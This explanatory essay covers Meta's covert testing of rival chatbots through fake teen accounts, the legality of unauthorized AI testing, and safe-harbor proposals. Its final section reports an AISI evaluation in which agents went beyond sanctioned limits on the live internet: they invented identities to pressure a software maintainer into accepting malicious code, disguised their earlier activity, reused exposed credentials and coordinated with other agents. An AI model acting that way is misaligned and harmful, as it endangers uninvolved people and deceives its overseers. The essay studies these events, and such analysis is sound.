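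The project was still active on 21 April 2026, so it lasted at least seven and a half months, perhaps with breaks. Ten days later, Infobae's *Meta elimina más de 700 empleos asociados al entrenamiento de modelos* (2026) reported plans to cut more than 700 jobs at Covalen, including about 500 data annotator jobs. We don't know whether the cuts ended Cannes or whether it had already finished.

Some later accounts got basic facts wrong. IBTimes UK's *Meta Secretly Paid Workers to Pose as Teenagers to Target Rival AI* reported that the spreadsheet contained nearly 38,000 prompts, ten times the actual number. It also quoted Rumman Chowdhury as calling the project "month-long", but Mint's fuller quotation has "monthslong".

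### What each side said

Meta didn't deny the project. Its spokesperson told WIRED that anyone who doubted such testing was industry-standard misunderstood "how technology companies work to refine and improve their systems". Meta also said it doesn't use competitor benchmarking to train its AI models. La Opinión's *Meta usó contratistas disfrazados de adolescentes para espiar los chatbots* (2026) claims that Meta added this only after WIRED published its story, but Mint presents it as part of Meta's statement to WIRED.

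Covalen didn't respond to WIRED. One of its internal documents called Cannes "comprehensive AI safety benchmarking" and said it produced "critical datasets for model comparison and compliance".

Chowdhury accepted that a large set of youth-safety prompts could help people compare chatbots' protections. But according to Mint, she thought the scale, the lack of transparency and Meta's failure to tell its rivals set Cannes apart from publicly known safety benchmarks. She also said the project appeared "designed to systematically break those rules", apparently meaning the rivals' terms of service, and that it belonged to a "governance gray zone where safety becomes a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices".

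None of the three rivals had authorised the test. Character.AI called it a violation of its terms and of "the characters and worlds our community has created". OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company was "looking into the issue" and declined to comment further. Google said it didn't know what the test was for. It reviewed sample prompts from WIRED and said Gemini seemed to have responded in line with its safety policies, though nobody outside Google appears to have checked this.

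Reports differ on whether the test broke Google's terms. Mint and The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* report that Google said it didn't have the information to tell. The Next Web writes that all three companies' terms bar this kind of testing. Google's terms may well forbid what the contractors did, but by omitting Google's statement, The Next Web could easily mislead readers into thinking Google had accused Meta of a violation.

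Some of the contractors were worried too. One former worker said colleagues feared that a chatbot might answer a prompt about a minor with child sexual abuse material, and that they would then have helped create or save it. Two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED thought they did not amount to such material. Another contractor asked whether the project was secretly collecting rivals' material for Meta's benefit. This is close to Chowdhury's suspicion, though a contractor who fills in spreadsheets may not know what the client does with them.

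### How Cannes compares with other tests

The table compares Cannes with an agreed test between two companies, two watchdog studies and the US government's covert tests.

| Test | Size | Length | Did the tested company know? | Were the results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Cannes | More than 45,000 prompts in one round | At least seven and a half months | Apparently not until WIRED asked about it | No |
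| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | About 1,250 conversations in Anthropic's largest test | June to early July | Yes, by agreement | Yes, by both companies |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate on ChatGPT, 2025 | 60 prompts on three accounts, plus 1,200 responses through the developer interface | Up to two hours per account | Not during the test | Yes |
| Common Sense Media on ChatGPT for Teens, 2026 | More than 4,000 prompts | One round before launch and five weeks after it | OpenAI confirmed that the teen features were live and later saw a draft | Yes |
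| GAO on four chatbots, 2026 | One long test per chatbot | Less than 12 hours each | Only afterwards | Yes, without the prompts |

GAO's results and Common Sense Media's results for ChatGPT for Teens both came out after WIRED's report. Their work shows that others use some of the same methods, but we can't infer from it what was standard when Cannes began.

### Comparing a rival's product with your own

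Meta's defence is strongest on benchmarking. OpenAI and Anthropic both called evaluating other companies' models standard during a dispute over access to Claude. Google also had contractors study a rival's replies before Meta did. According to The Next Web, Business Insider reported in 2025 that contractors working on Google's Bard, the chatbot that later became Gemini, had compared its answers with ChatGPT's and then rewritten Bard's answers to match or beat them.

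But the Bard project is an awkward precedent for Meta, because Google used the comparison directly in developing its product. If companies usually benchmark this way, it is reasonable to suspect that Meta also used its rivals' answers to improve its own chatbots. The precedent isn't evidence that Meta did so, and the company denies using the answers in the most direct way.

Comparing safeguards can also improve safety. In June 2025, Meta's own red teamers found that its chatbots failed on more than half of their prompts about suicide and self-harm. Sending the same prompts to three rivals could have shown whether Meta's chatbots were unusually weak or the prompts unusually hard. The August round ended about two months after the June finding, so this may have been its purpose, though none of the reports connects the two.

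A company whose products reach millions of teenagers has good reason to find out which protections work in other companies' chatbots. The British organisation Internet Matters found that 64% of children aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots, according to The Decoder. Among those aged 9 to 12, 58% said they used them, despite a minimum age of 13.

### Scale, length and human testers

The size of Meta's test doesn't by itself show that its purpose was something other than safety. Meta's contractors sent about eleven times as many prompts in one round as Common Sense Media used in its whole assessment of ChatGPT for Teens. But Anthropic recommends at least 1,000 items for a simple single-prompt test, and a tester who wanted that many for each combination of three chatbots, five subjects and three ages would need 45,000 prompts. We don't know whether Covalen designed its test this way.

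Other comparisons have been about as large. Cisco sent about 37,000 prompts to 15 models, and Anthropic's largest test of OpenAI's models had about 52,000 turns of conversation. But software played the user in Anthropic's test, while Cannes needed hundreds of people. Cannes's 45,000 prompts also came from only one round, so the whole project may have been much larger.

A long test can be useful because chatbots change. After OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, for example, a tester could repeat earlier prompts to see whether the replies improved. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to users under 18 in late 2025. After that, a tester using an account registered to a child could have checked little except whether the block worked. The contractors may then have dropped Character.AI or changed the ages on their accounts, but it is unclear from the reports which they did.

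Using human testers is also common. According to Infobae, Covalen's staff already wrote complex prompts to find the limits of AI models and checked whether automated systems recognised banned content. Watchdogs use human testers too. The test that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to is a weaker precedent for human testing because it relied heavily on software.

### Invented children

Reporters were posing as minors to test chatbots at least two years before the August 2025 round. Fortune (2023) described how Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post tested Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, by posing as users aged 13 and 15. The chatbot frequently had inappropriate conversations with him about sex and drugs. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal tested Meta's own chatbots the same way, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT.

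The precedents for posing as children all come from reporters and watchdogs, who weren't developing a competing chatbot. Like those testers, Meta's contractors could say that teen safeguards only switch on for a child's account. Google's contractors compared answers, and nothing in the account of their work suggests that they posed as children. OpenAI and Anthropic used developer interfaces, not consumer accounts.

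Meta could have asked its rivals for test accounts with the age set to 13. It could then have tested the protections without deceiving anyone, and each rival could have kept the prompts out of its records of real children in crisis. But a rival could also have watched those accounts or given them stricter safeguards, which is a legitimate reason to keep a test secret while it is running.

### Secrecy after the test

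Keeping a safety test secret is much harder to justify once the test is over. Before publishing, GAO and Common Sense Media both gave the companies they had tested a chance to respond. Meta's contractors finished their August round of testing about ten months before WIRED's report, and the rivals apparently learned of it only through WIRED.

If a contractor had found that a rival's chatbot gave dangerous advice to a child who said she was suicidal, Meta would have known about the fault, but the only company able to fix it would not. I think this is the strongest objection to calling Cannes a safety project, and it holds even if the test broke no law and gave Meta no commercial advantage.

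A company can't decide whether to fix a fault it doesn't know about. Meta had itself acted on findings about its chatbots. It complained about the Wall Street Journal's method, but it also took "additional measures" to make it harder for users to push the chatbots into extreme conversations, according to DailyAI. Telling a company about a fault doesn't guarantee a fix, though. TechSpot reported that one sexualised character was still available two months after the Journal had shown Meta evidence about it.

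Companies usually keep comparisons with competitors private. Google's comparison of Bard with ChatGPT and OpenAI's tests of Claude both became public through news reports. Meta can fairly say that unpublished results are normal in this kind of work, but that is a norm of product research. Watchdogs publish their results because their tests are meant to inform the public, and OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their joint exercise.

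### Does the combination matter?

Cannes combined the disguise watchdogs use with the secrecy of product research, and neither practice justifies using both. Nearly every feature of Cannes has a precedent, which is why Meta's defence sounds plausible, but the precedents come from these two practices, which have different justifications. Watchdogs deceive the companies they test, and in return the public learns what they found. Companies keep their comparisons private, but the known examples don't involve hundreds of people pretending to be children.

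The lack of an exact precedent isn't enough to support Chowdhury's argument from the combination, because any project looks unprecedented if you describe it in enough detail. But the combination matters here because its features affect each other. Deception is easier to defend if the tester publishes the results, and unpublished results are less worrying if the tester has nothing to gain from them. Meta did not publish its results, and it competes with all three companies whose chatbots it tested.

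Another problem with her comparison is that she measured Cannes against publicly known benchmarks, which wouldn't include a secret test at another company. Cannes itself ran for months before WIRED reported on it, so the lack of other known cases is only weak evidence that no other company does this. Meta may know more than outsiders about what its competitors do.

In a statement to WIRED, Meta's spokesperson didn't name another company that had tested rivals through children's accounts or cite any guidance that recommends doing so. A company that calls something an industry standard should be able to give some evidence for it. The evidence supports Meta's claim about benchmarking, and probably its claim to have followed common practice in using contractors and keeping the results private, but it doesn't show that Cannes as a whole was standard practice.

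The rivals' reactions are weak evidence that such tests weren't routine. Character.AI called the test a violation and OpenAI started looking into it, while we might expect companies to respond to a routine test as they do to ordinary benchmarking. But a company that secretly tested its own rivals would also have reason to sound surprised, so we can't tell from their reactions what the industry does.

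### What did Meta do with the answers?

The documents WIRED reviewed don't show whether or how Meta used the replies. This is the largest gap in the case, because the same spreadsheet could help a company protect children, catch up with a competitor, or both.

Ticong distinguishes between training a model on rivals' answers and studying those answers to compare safety behaviour, shape internal rules or check compliance. Meta's denial covers only training, so Meta could keep to it and still use the replies to write guidelines for its staff, adjust its filters or decide which questions its chatbots should refuse. The denial is therefore compatible with the spokesperson's remark about companies refining and improving their systems.

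Some of those uses would be good for children. Meta could learn when other chatbots refuse dangerous requests and when they refer teenagers to help, then adopt whatever works best. Few people would object if Meta improved its crisis responses by copying Google's.

A comparison could also lead Meta to relax its safeguards if it found that its chatbots refused more often than its rivals' did. This worry has some basis. According to DailyAI, the Wall Street Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted fewer guardrails so that the company's chatbots would be more engaging than ChatGPT and Claude. He also resisted proposals to limit companion chatbots to older teenagers, TechSpot reported, although Meta later barred registered teen accounts from user-created chatbots after employees pressed for restrictions.

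Meta went further in January 2026 and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. La Opinión attributes the decision to growing legal pressure. Cannes was probably still running then and may have influenced Meta, but there is no direct evidence of this.

The word "compliance" in Covalen's document suggests another possible motive. A company facing lawsuits over child safety might want to show a court or regulator that its competitors' chatbots fail just as often. This is speculation, but it would explain why Meta wanted the same prompts tested on several rivals for so long. The comparison would be a poor defence, because a failure can still do harm when other companies' products share it.

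Chowdhury's charge of anticompetitive use depends on what Meta did with its rivals' answers. Companies often learn from each other's products, and this is usually part of competition. The charge would be strong if Meta had used the answers to build a competing product without doing the underlying work, but weak if it had used them only to rewrite its advice to suicidal teenagers. Chowdhury saw sample prompts and a summary, from which she could tell how the project worked but not what Meta did with the results.

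Meta could answer much of this without releasing any prompts. It could publish each chatbot's failure rate by subject, say when it ran each round of testing, and list the changes it made to its own products as a result. Outsiders would still have to trust Meta's account, but the rivals could compare the figures with their own records.

There seems to have been little public follow-up. The US Federal Trade Commission has an inquiry into AI and child safety that covers Meta, OpenAI and Google, but it opened in September 2025, about nine months before WIRED's report. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced what it found when it looked into the issue, and no rival or regulator seems to have complained publicly about Cannes. That doesn't mean the rivals accepted the test, since they may have complained to Meta privately, and a company that sued might have to reveal in court how its own chatbot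 had answered the prompts.

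## Do terms of service and the law allow testing without permission?

In the United States, someone who opens a dummy account to test a chatbot usually breaks the company's terms of service but probably commits no crime. The company can close the account and may be able to sue. The tester takes a bigger risk by continuing after the company has blocked them, by using the answers to build a competing product, or by getting the chatbot to produce sexual material involving children.

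### What OpenAI's terms forbid

Anyone who uses ChatGPT accepts OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) as a contract. The terms require accurate information at registration, so a tester who enters a false birth date breaks them. The terms also forbid sharing a login and bypassing the service's protections. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which users must also follow, ban "unsolicited safety testing", impersonation and sexual roleplay involving minors.

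The current version of these policies took effect on 20 November 2026, seven months after the last date WIRED found Meta's project active. But the ban on unsolicited safety testing is older, since The Next Web listed it in June. OpenAI had also revised its policies in October 2025, after the contractors' August round, so different rules may have applied to different rounds.

OpenAI's policies ban "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it, but allow "model evaluation and benchmarking." A researcher who sends ChatGPT a few hundred biology questions to see which ones it refuses could be doing either. Read literally, the ban also covers watchdogs' tests with fake teen accounts. OpenAI seems to tolerate these tests. In its quoted replies to Common Sense Media's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, for example, it didn't object to the fake accounts. But under its terms, OpenAI can still enforce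 a rule it has let people break, so a watchdog can't treat this tolerance as permission.

Under the same terms, users own the answers they receive, so copying a chatbot's replies into a spreadsheet doesn't take OpenAI's property. But the terms bar users from using the replies to develop models that compete with OpenAI's.

The November policies explicitly bar users from turning OpenAI's output into training data for a substitute model. Users also can't use it to write marking schemes for that model's training, or to score, correct or filter its training data. The ban applies even if the output came from an evaluation or a contractor did the work.

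These details matter for a case like Meta's because the company denied only that it trained its models on rivals' answers. Under the new rules, a developer that used ChatGPT's replies to decide which of its own model's answers to reward would break the contract, even if none of ChatGPT's words entered the training data. The rules are less clear about a developer that reads the replies and then rewrites its guidelines for staff.

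OpenAI may grant exceptions to partners case by case, but its policies contain no general exception for researchers. A user who breaks the rules can lose their account, but can appeal. Most disputes go to private arbitration, though OpenAI can ask a court for an order to stop someone misusing the service. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same bans on bypassing protections and building competing models. Those terms may have applied to some of Meta's contractors, since Covalen operates in Ireland.

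### What the other companies forbid

According to Ticong, Character.AI bans misrepresented personas and attempts to evade its technical measures, and Google restricts misleading activity. The Next Web reports that Google also forbids getting around its safety filters. A tester with an invented identity would have trouble complying with either company's rules, although Google told reporters that it couldn't determine whether Meta had broken its terms.

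Anthropic's Acceptable Use Policy is part of its contract with consumers. The policy allows some security testing with Claude, such as checking a system the user owns for weaknesses, but this permission covers using Claude as a tool, not testing Claude itself. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of company policies, reports that the version in force since 12 November 2026 bans training other models on Claude's output without authorization. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) explains that the company may adjust its restrictions by contract for government customers. US government auditors who pose as ordinary users, as GAO's did, have no such contract for their test.

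Meta has restricted testers too. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers and listed Meta among the companies whose terms prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards. Even if testing a competitor's safeguards without permission is standard in the industry, these companies' terms, including Meta's, prohibited it.

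This means common practice is a poor guide to what a tester has permission to do. Meta could still be right about what companies do, because people often break terms of service.

### Breach of contract and computer crime

A company that sues for breach of contract normally has to show how much the breach cost it. A few thousand chatbot replies cost little to produce, so a court order to stop the testing may be worth more to the company than damages. A contract claim can succeed where a claim under computer-crime law fails. The data company hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles, and in April 2022 a federal appeals court doubted that this violated computer-crime law. Later that year, a trial judge ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using contractors who logged in through fake profiles.

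The main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids people to access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and companies can sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorized access, lying about one's age to a chatbot could be a federal crime.

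The Supreme Court rejected a similarly broad reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database for money, though he was allowed to use it only for police work. The Court overturned his conviction because the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse access they already have.

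ChatGPT lets anyone aged 13 or over register, so a tester who gives a false age mostly gets what a real teenager would get. This looks more like misusing an open gate than breaking through a closed one. But the Court didn't decide whether a gate has to be technical, such as a password, or whether a contract could also create one. It's also unclear how the idea applies to a jailbreak, in which the tester is allowed to enter prompts but uses them to get an answer the company tried to block.

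*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is closer to a chatbot test. Researchers planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers to test whether hiring websites discriminate, and they sued the government because they feared prosecution. The lead plaintiff, Christian Sandvig, was also the first author of the 2014 paper that described "sock puppet" audits of online platforms. A federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms isn't by itself a crime under the Act, so the researchers' plan wouldn't violate it. Other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling, but *Van Buren* lent support to the same conclusion a year later.

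Testers are in a weaker legal position once a company has told them to stop using its service. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a firm had violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter ordering it to stop. The ruling predates *Van Buren*, but a tester who opens new accounts to get around a ban would still face a real legal risk.

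### The Justice Department's promise

In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It defines this as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. The department also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites isn't enough on its own to justify federal charges.

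This makes the prosecution of a watchdog very unlikely, but the policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue, and a later administration can withdraw it. The policy also covers only security research, which may not include testing whether a chatbot will tell a 13-year-old how to hide an eating disorder. HackerOne runs programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI but had still not received any in January 2026.

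Companies have also made hacking accusations against people who were not trying to break into anything. Longpre and colleagues recount that when the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by arguing that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. A tester might therefore face a hacking accusation years later, in a lawsuit about something else.

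### The copyright rule

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. Researchers worried that a company might treat its model's protections as such measures. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and researchers petitioned for one that would cover testing generative AI for bias and other harms.

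In October 2024 the government declined to grant the exemption. The Copyright Office accepted that the research was valuable, but concluded that the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control over accounts and not from Section 1201. If the office is right, most testers don't violate the section, and an exemption wouldn't have stopped a company from closing their accounts. But the office's reasoning doesn't protect testers as an exemption would, because a company could still sue under Section 1201 and dispute that reasoning in court. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

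This law poses a greater legal risk to a competitor than to a university. Longpre and colleagues point out that some violations of Section 1201 are crimes if they are willful and for commercial advantage. A company that bypassed a rival's protections to improve its own chatbot would have to show either that no copyright protection was involved or that it wasn't seeking a commercial advantage.

### Tests that could produce illegal material

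Some tests could be illegal even if the company being tested approves of them. A tester who asks an image generator for sexual pictures of a child, to check that it refuses, may commit a crime if the generator produces them. Good intentions are not a general defence, and saving the pictures as evidence can be a second offence. Longpre and colleagues note that the risk is greatest with systems that generate images or video. Sexual text about children carries less risk in the United States, where federal law on child sexual abuse material mainly covers images, but obscenity law can still apply.

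WIRED had two lawyers review examples from Meta's project, and they found neither solicitation of child sexual abuse material nor illegal obscenity, according to The Next Web. Their opinion doesn't settle whether every other prompt was legal, and the replies are even less certain because a tester doesn't control what a chatbot sends back.

A tester could also attract the authorities' attention without producing anything illegal. OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material and other conduct related to child sexual abuse to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The company's staff may be unable to tell a contractor's sexual prompts from those of a real child or an abuser.

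A company can't solve this problem by giving testers permission, because only the state can waive a criminal law. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups to test whether models can produce this material. At the time, British developers had no legally safe way to run such a test, since creating the images was an offence even if the purpose was to prevent them. The amendment would protect only government-approved testers, which is probably right for material this harmful, but it would leave out a journalist or watchdog who tests without telling anyone.

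### The case for a safe harbor

For other kinds of test, the companies could remove most of the legal risk themselves. Longpre and colleagues ask them to adopt two safe harbors, which are promises not to punish good-faith testers who follow stated rules. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue, treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waive any conflicting terms of service. Under the technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, offer an appeal if it did, and restore any account suspended by mistake.

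In return, testers would have to stay within the systems the company had opened to testing, protect other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company couldn't be the only judge of whether someone had acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves, so a researcher who had embarrassed either company couldn't rely much on its promise.

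The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that researchers need this protection. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him after he found that its image generator copied existing work. They based their account of how the rules discourage researchers on informal conversations with colleagues, a sample they call imperfect because it leaves out everyone who was too worried to start. Leaving those people out would understate the problem, though people with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk, which would overstate it.

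Companies worry about people who misuse a model and then claim they were doing research. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon looks the same in the logs as a researcher testing whether the model will give them. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor should depend on what people do, which a court or reviewer can check afterwards, so someone who kept the instructions and told nobody would have no protection.

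This works well for the legal safe harbor, which only matters once somebody is thinking of suing. It works less well for accounts, because a company that sees dangerous requests has to decide within hours whether to suspend the account. The paper suggests that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and give them access that the company can trace. But a company could recognise those researchers and treat them differently, and access through a developer interface would miss the age settings of a consumer app. For tests with dummy accounts, the paper's other suggestion, a fair appeal after a suspension, is more useful.

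### What companies have adopted

OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. OpenAI now bans unsolicited safety testing, which makes the scope even less clear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) concluded that none of the seven developers in the original review offered comprehensive protection. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for such protection. Several prominent AI companies had promised at the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

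In January 2026, HackerOne announced a standard safe harbor for AI research that covers testing a model's behaviour and bypassing its safeguards (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else does. According to HackerOne, the company can't decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw the protection retroactively. These terms are close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for.

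The weakness of HackerOne's AI safe harbor is that companies have to opt in, whereas its older safe harbor for ordinary security research is on by default in new programmes. Adopting the AI version also doesn't widen the list of systems a researcher can test, so a company could display the badge and still exclude its consumer chatbot. CyberScoop reported at the launch that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of their own research programmes.

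In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty program that pays people who report safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). The program covers, for example, attacks that hijack an AI agent and make it leak a user's private data. It excludes jailbreaks, though researchers can apply to private campaigns on particular dangers such as biological weapons. OpenAI selects the participants in those campaigns and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement. If a watchdog found ChatGPT giving diet advice to a child with an eating disorder, its report might qualify under a clause on flaws that lead directly to harm, but only if the problem had a specific fix and OpenAI agreed to consider the case.

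Anthropic's disclosure policy is more open about publication. The company supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find and asks to coordinate the timing, according to CyberScoop. But to meet its definition of good faith, a tester must have no purpose other than finding a reportable vulnerability and must do no more than is needed to prove it exists. Those limits suit a search for a security flaw in a login page but are a poor fit for safety evaluation, because measuring how often a chatbot fails takes far more prompts than proving that it can.

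Bounties also send each report to a single company, although a jailbreak for one model may work on others. Longpre and colleagues found that, without clear norms, researchers often told only close contacts about their most sensitive results. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which shares some authors with that study, addresses how flaws are disclosed, and HackerOne cites it among the recommendations behind its AI safe harbor. A shared reporting system could warn every affected developer at once, but having more recipients would make it harder to keep the details from attackers.

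### Should a safe harbor cover a competitor?

Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposal for independent, public-interest research. But they also adopt the principle, from an earlier plan for social media, that protection should depend on the conditions of access and not on who gets access. Under that principle, a competitor that followed the rules would qualify for protection. A flaw is equally dangerous to a teenager whether Meta or a university finds it, and large developers have the money and staff to find flaws that others would miss.

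It would also be hard to define who counts as a competitor. Many academics and some watchdogs take money from AI companies. If a company could exclude anyone with a link to a rival, it could exclude a large part of the field.

The usual definition of good faith is a problem for competitors, but not necessarily a decisive one. HackerOne's version for security research requires the tester to access the system "solely" for good-faith testing, and a company that also wants to improve its own product has a second purpose. But under the same definition, the tester must use the results mainly to make that class of online service, or its users, safer. Meta could argue that its chatbot belongs to the same class as ChatGPT, so better protections for its teenage users would count.

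There are stronger reasons to treat competitors differently. A safe harbor is mainly for people who would abandon their research if threatened with legal action, and Meta isn't one of them. A large developer can also negotiate access, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. If a company promised not to block research against its own interests, as the proposal asks, rivals could study its product indefinitely in the name of safety.

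A reasonable compromise would be to cover competitors under tighter conditions. They would have to tell the tested company about serious flaws, publish their failure rates, and keep the answers away from anyone who develops their own models. The last condition would be hard for outsiders to check, so an independent body might have to hold the data. It would also remove most of the commercial benefit to the competitor, which would help show whether safety was the reason for the test.

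Meta's project wouldn't have qualified even under the more generous view. The proposal requires testers to report flaws promptly, and Meta apparently reported none to its rivals.

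## How should a test be run so that it harms no one?

When a developer agrees to a test, its permission covers only its own systems. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a trusted partner of both companies. During the tests, AI agents sent malicious files to strangers who had not agreed to take part, and tried to get harmful code into a real software project.

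A chatbot that only answers questions can do little direct harm to anyone outside the conversation, but an agent can open accounts, send messages and run code, so a badly contained test can hurt people who don't know about it. Several such cases became public in the summer of 2026, and evaluators began to argue about how to run a test as well as what to measure.

### AISI's tests of 25–28 July

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. An agent had to break into a range and retrieve a protected piece of data. In 122 runs across seven models, AISI found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test's limits.

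| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code for a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

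AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

The runs in the table weren't independent, so the figures of 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol can't be read simply as failure rates. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a login credential that another company's agent had left exposed. A single agent's behaviour may therefore account for much of the total, including part of OpenAI's share.

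AISI identified several causes in its own setup. It had given the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block requests for help with attacks. Its monitoring wasn't designed to track the test in real time. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs with correct prompts.

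The instructions were also incomplete. According to OpenAI, they listed the networks the agents could attack and several off-limits systems, but didn't cover what the agents could do on the open internet. AISI had thought that alignment-trained models might not need such instructions.

### Why testers take the protections off

Evaluators switch filters off because blocked requests would keep them from seeing what the model can do. A government wants to know what would happen if an attacker got past the filters or stole a copy of the model that has no filters.

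Evaluators allow internet access for a similar reason. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several leading developers, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can be unrealistic and underestimate the danger. This justifies giving agents some access, but an agent doesn't need to be able to write to strangers in order to download common tools.

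Testing a model without its protections shows little about how often the public product would fail. It comes closer to measuring what the model can do than how it behaves in ordinary use. Evaluators who remove those protections therefore need stronger barriers around the test. AISI removed the model's filters and also left the network open.

Switching off the classifiers explains why nothing blocked the agents, but it doesn't explain why they tried to deceive people. The classifiers are separate from the model, which still had the training that is supposed to teach it to respect limits. The tests were designed to measure what the agents could do, but they also unintentionally measured what the agents tend to do. The evidence about these tendencies is limited because AISI had set the agents a hacking task and sometimes made it seem impossible, but the lack of classifiers alone doesn't discredit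 it.

### What AISI and the companies disagree about

AISI treated the events as a serious security incident and described its set-up as "common practice in frontier AI evaluations". The companies emphasized the unusual conditions more. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". Anthropic said much the same about its own models, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*.

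These statements are compatible. AISI was describing how evaluators work, the companies were describing how customers use their models, and AISI agreed that the public doesn't get models in this form. But the companies' point doesn't address the risk to the maintainer, which came from the test itself. AISI concluded more broadly that capable agents can cause harm during a developer's or evaluator's own research, before any release.

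Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the disabled safeguards as those Anthropic uses with general-release models such as Fable 5. But Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to selected cybersecurity partners, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The relevant comparison for Mythos 5 is therefore with the protections those partners have, which may differ from the ones on Anthropic's public models.

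Meta's spokesperson offered common practice as a defence. AISI used the idea very differently, admitting that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already had tighter network controls in all its other evaluations. As models improve, a standard practice that was reasonable can become dangerous within a year, even if evaluators change nothing.

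### Did the agents think the people were real?

In August, AISI couldn't say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found a similar but less pronounced problem in other companies' models.

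According to Kumari, Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the original transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack on the project in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The gap between models is informative, but 83% isn't the chance that a fresh run would go wrong, because every replay starts partway through a run that did.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, but here the suspicion may have made it behave worse, since an agent that decides its victims are fictional has less reason to hold back. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right when the model has poor reasons to think it is in a simulation, but the advice is harder to apply when the evaluator has told it so.

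AISI and Anthropic also disagree about why newer models behaved better. The two explanations, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), are improved training and the models' awareness of being evaluated. If awareness is the explanation, good behaviour in a replay is weak evidence that an evaluator can safely give the model an open network.

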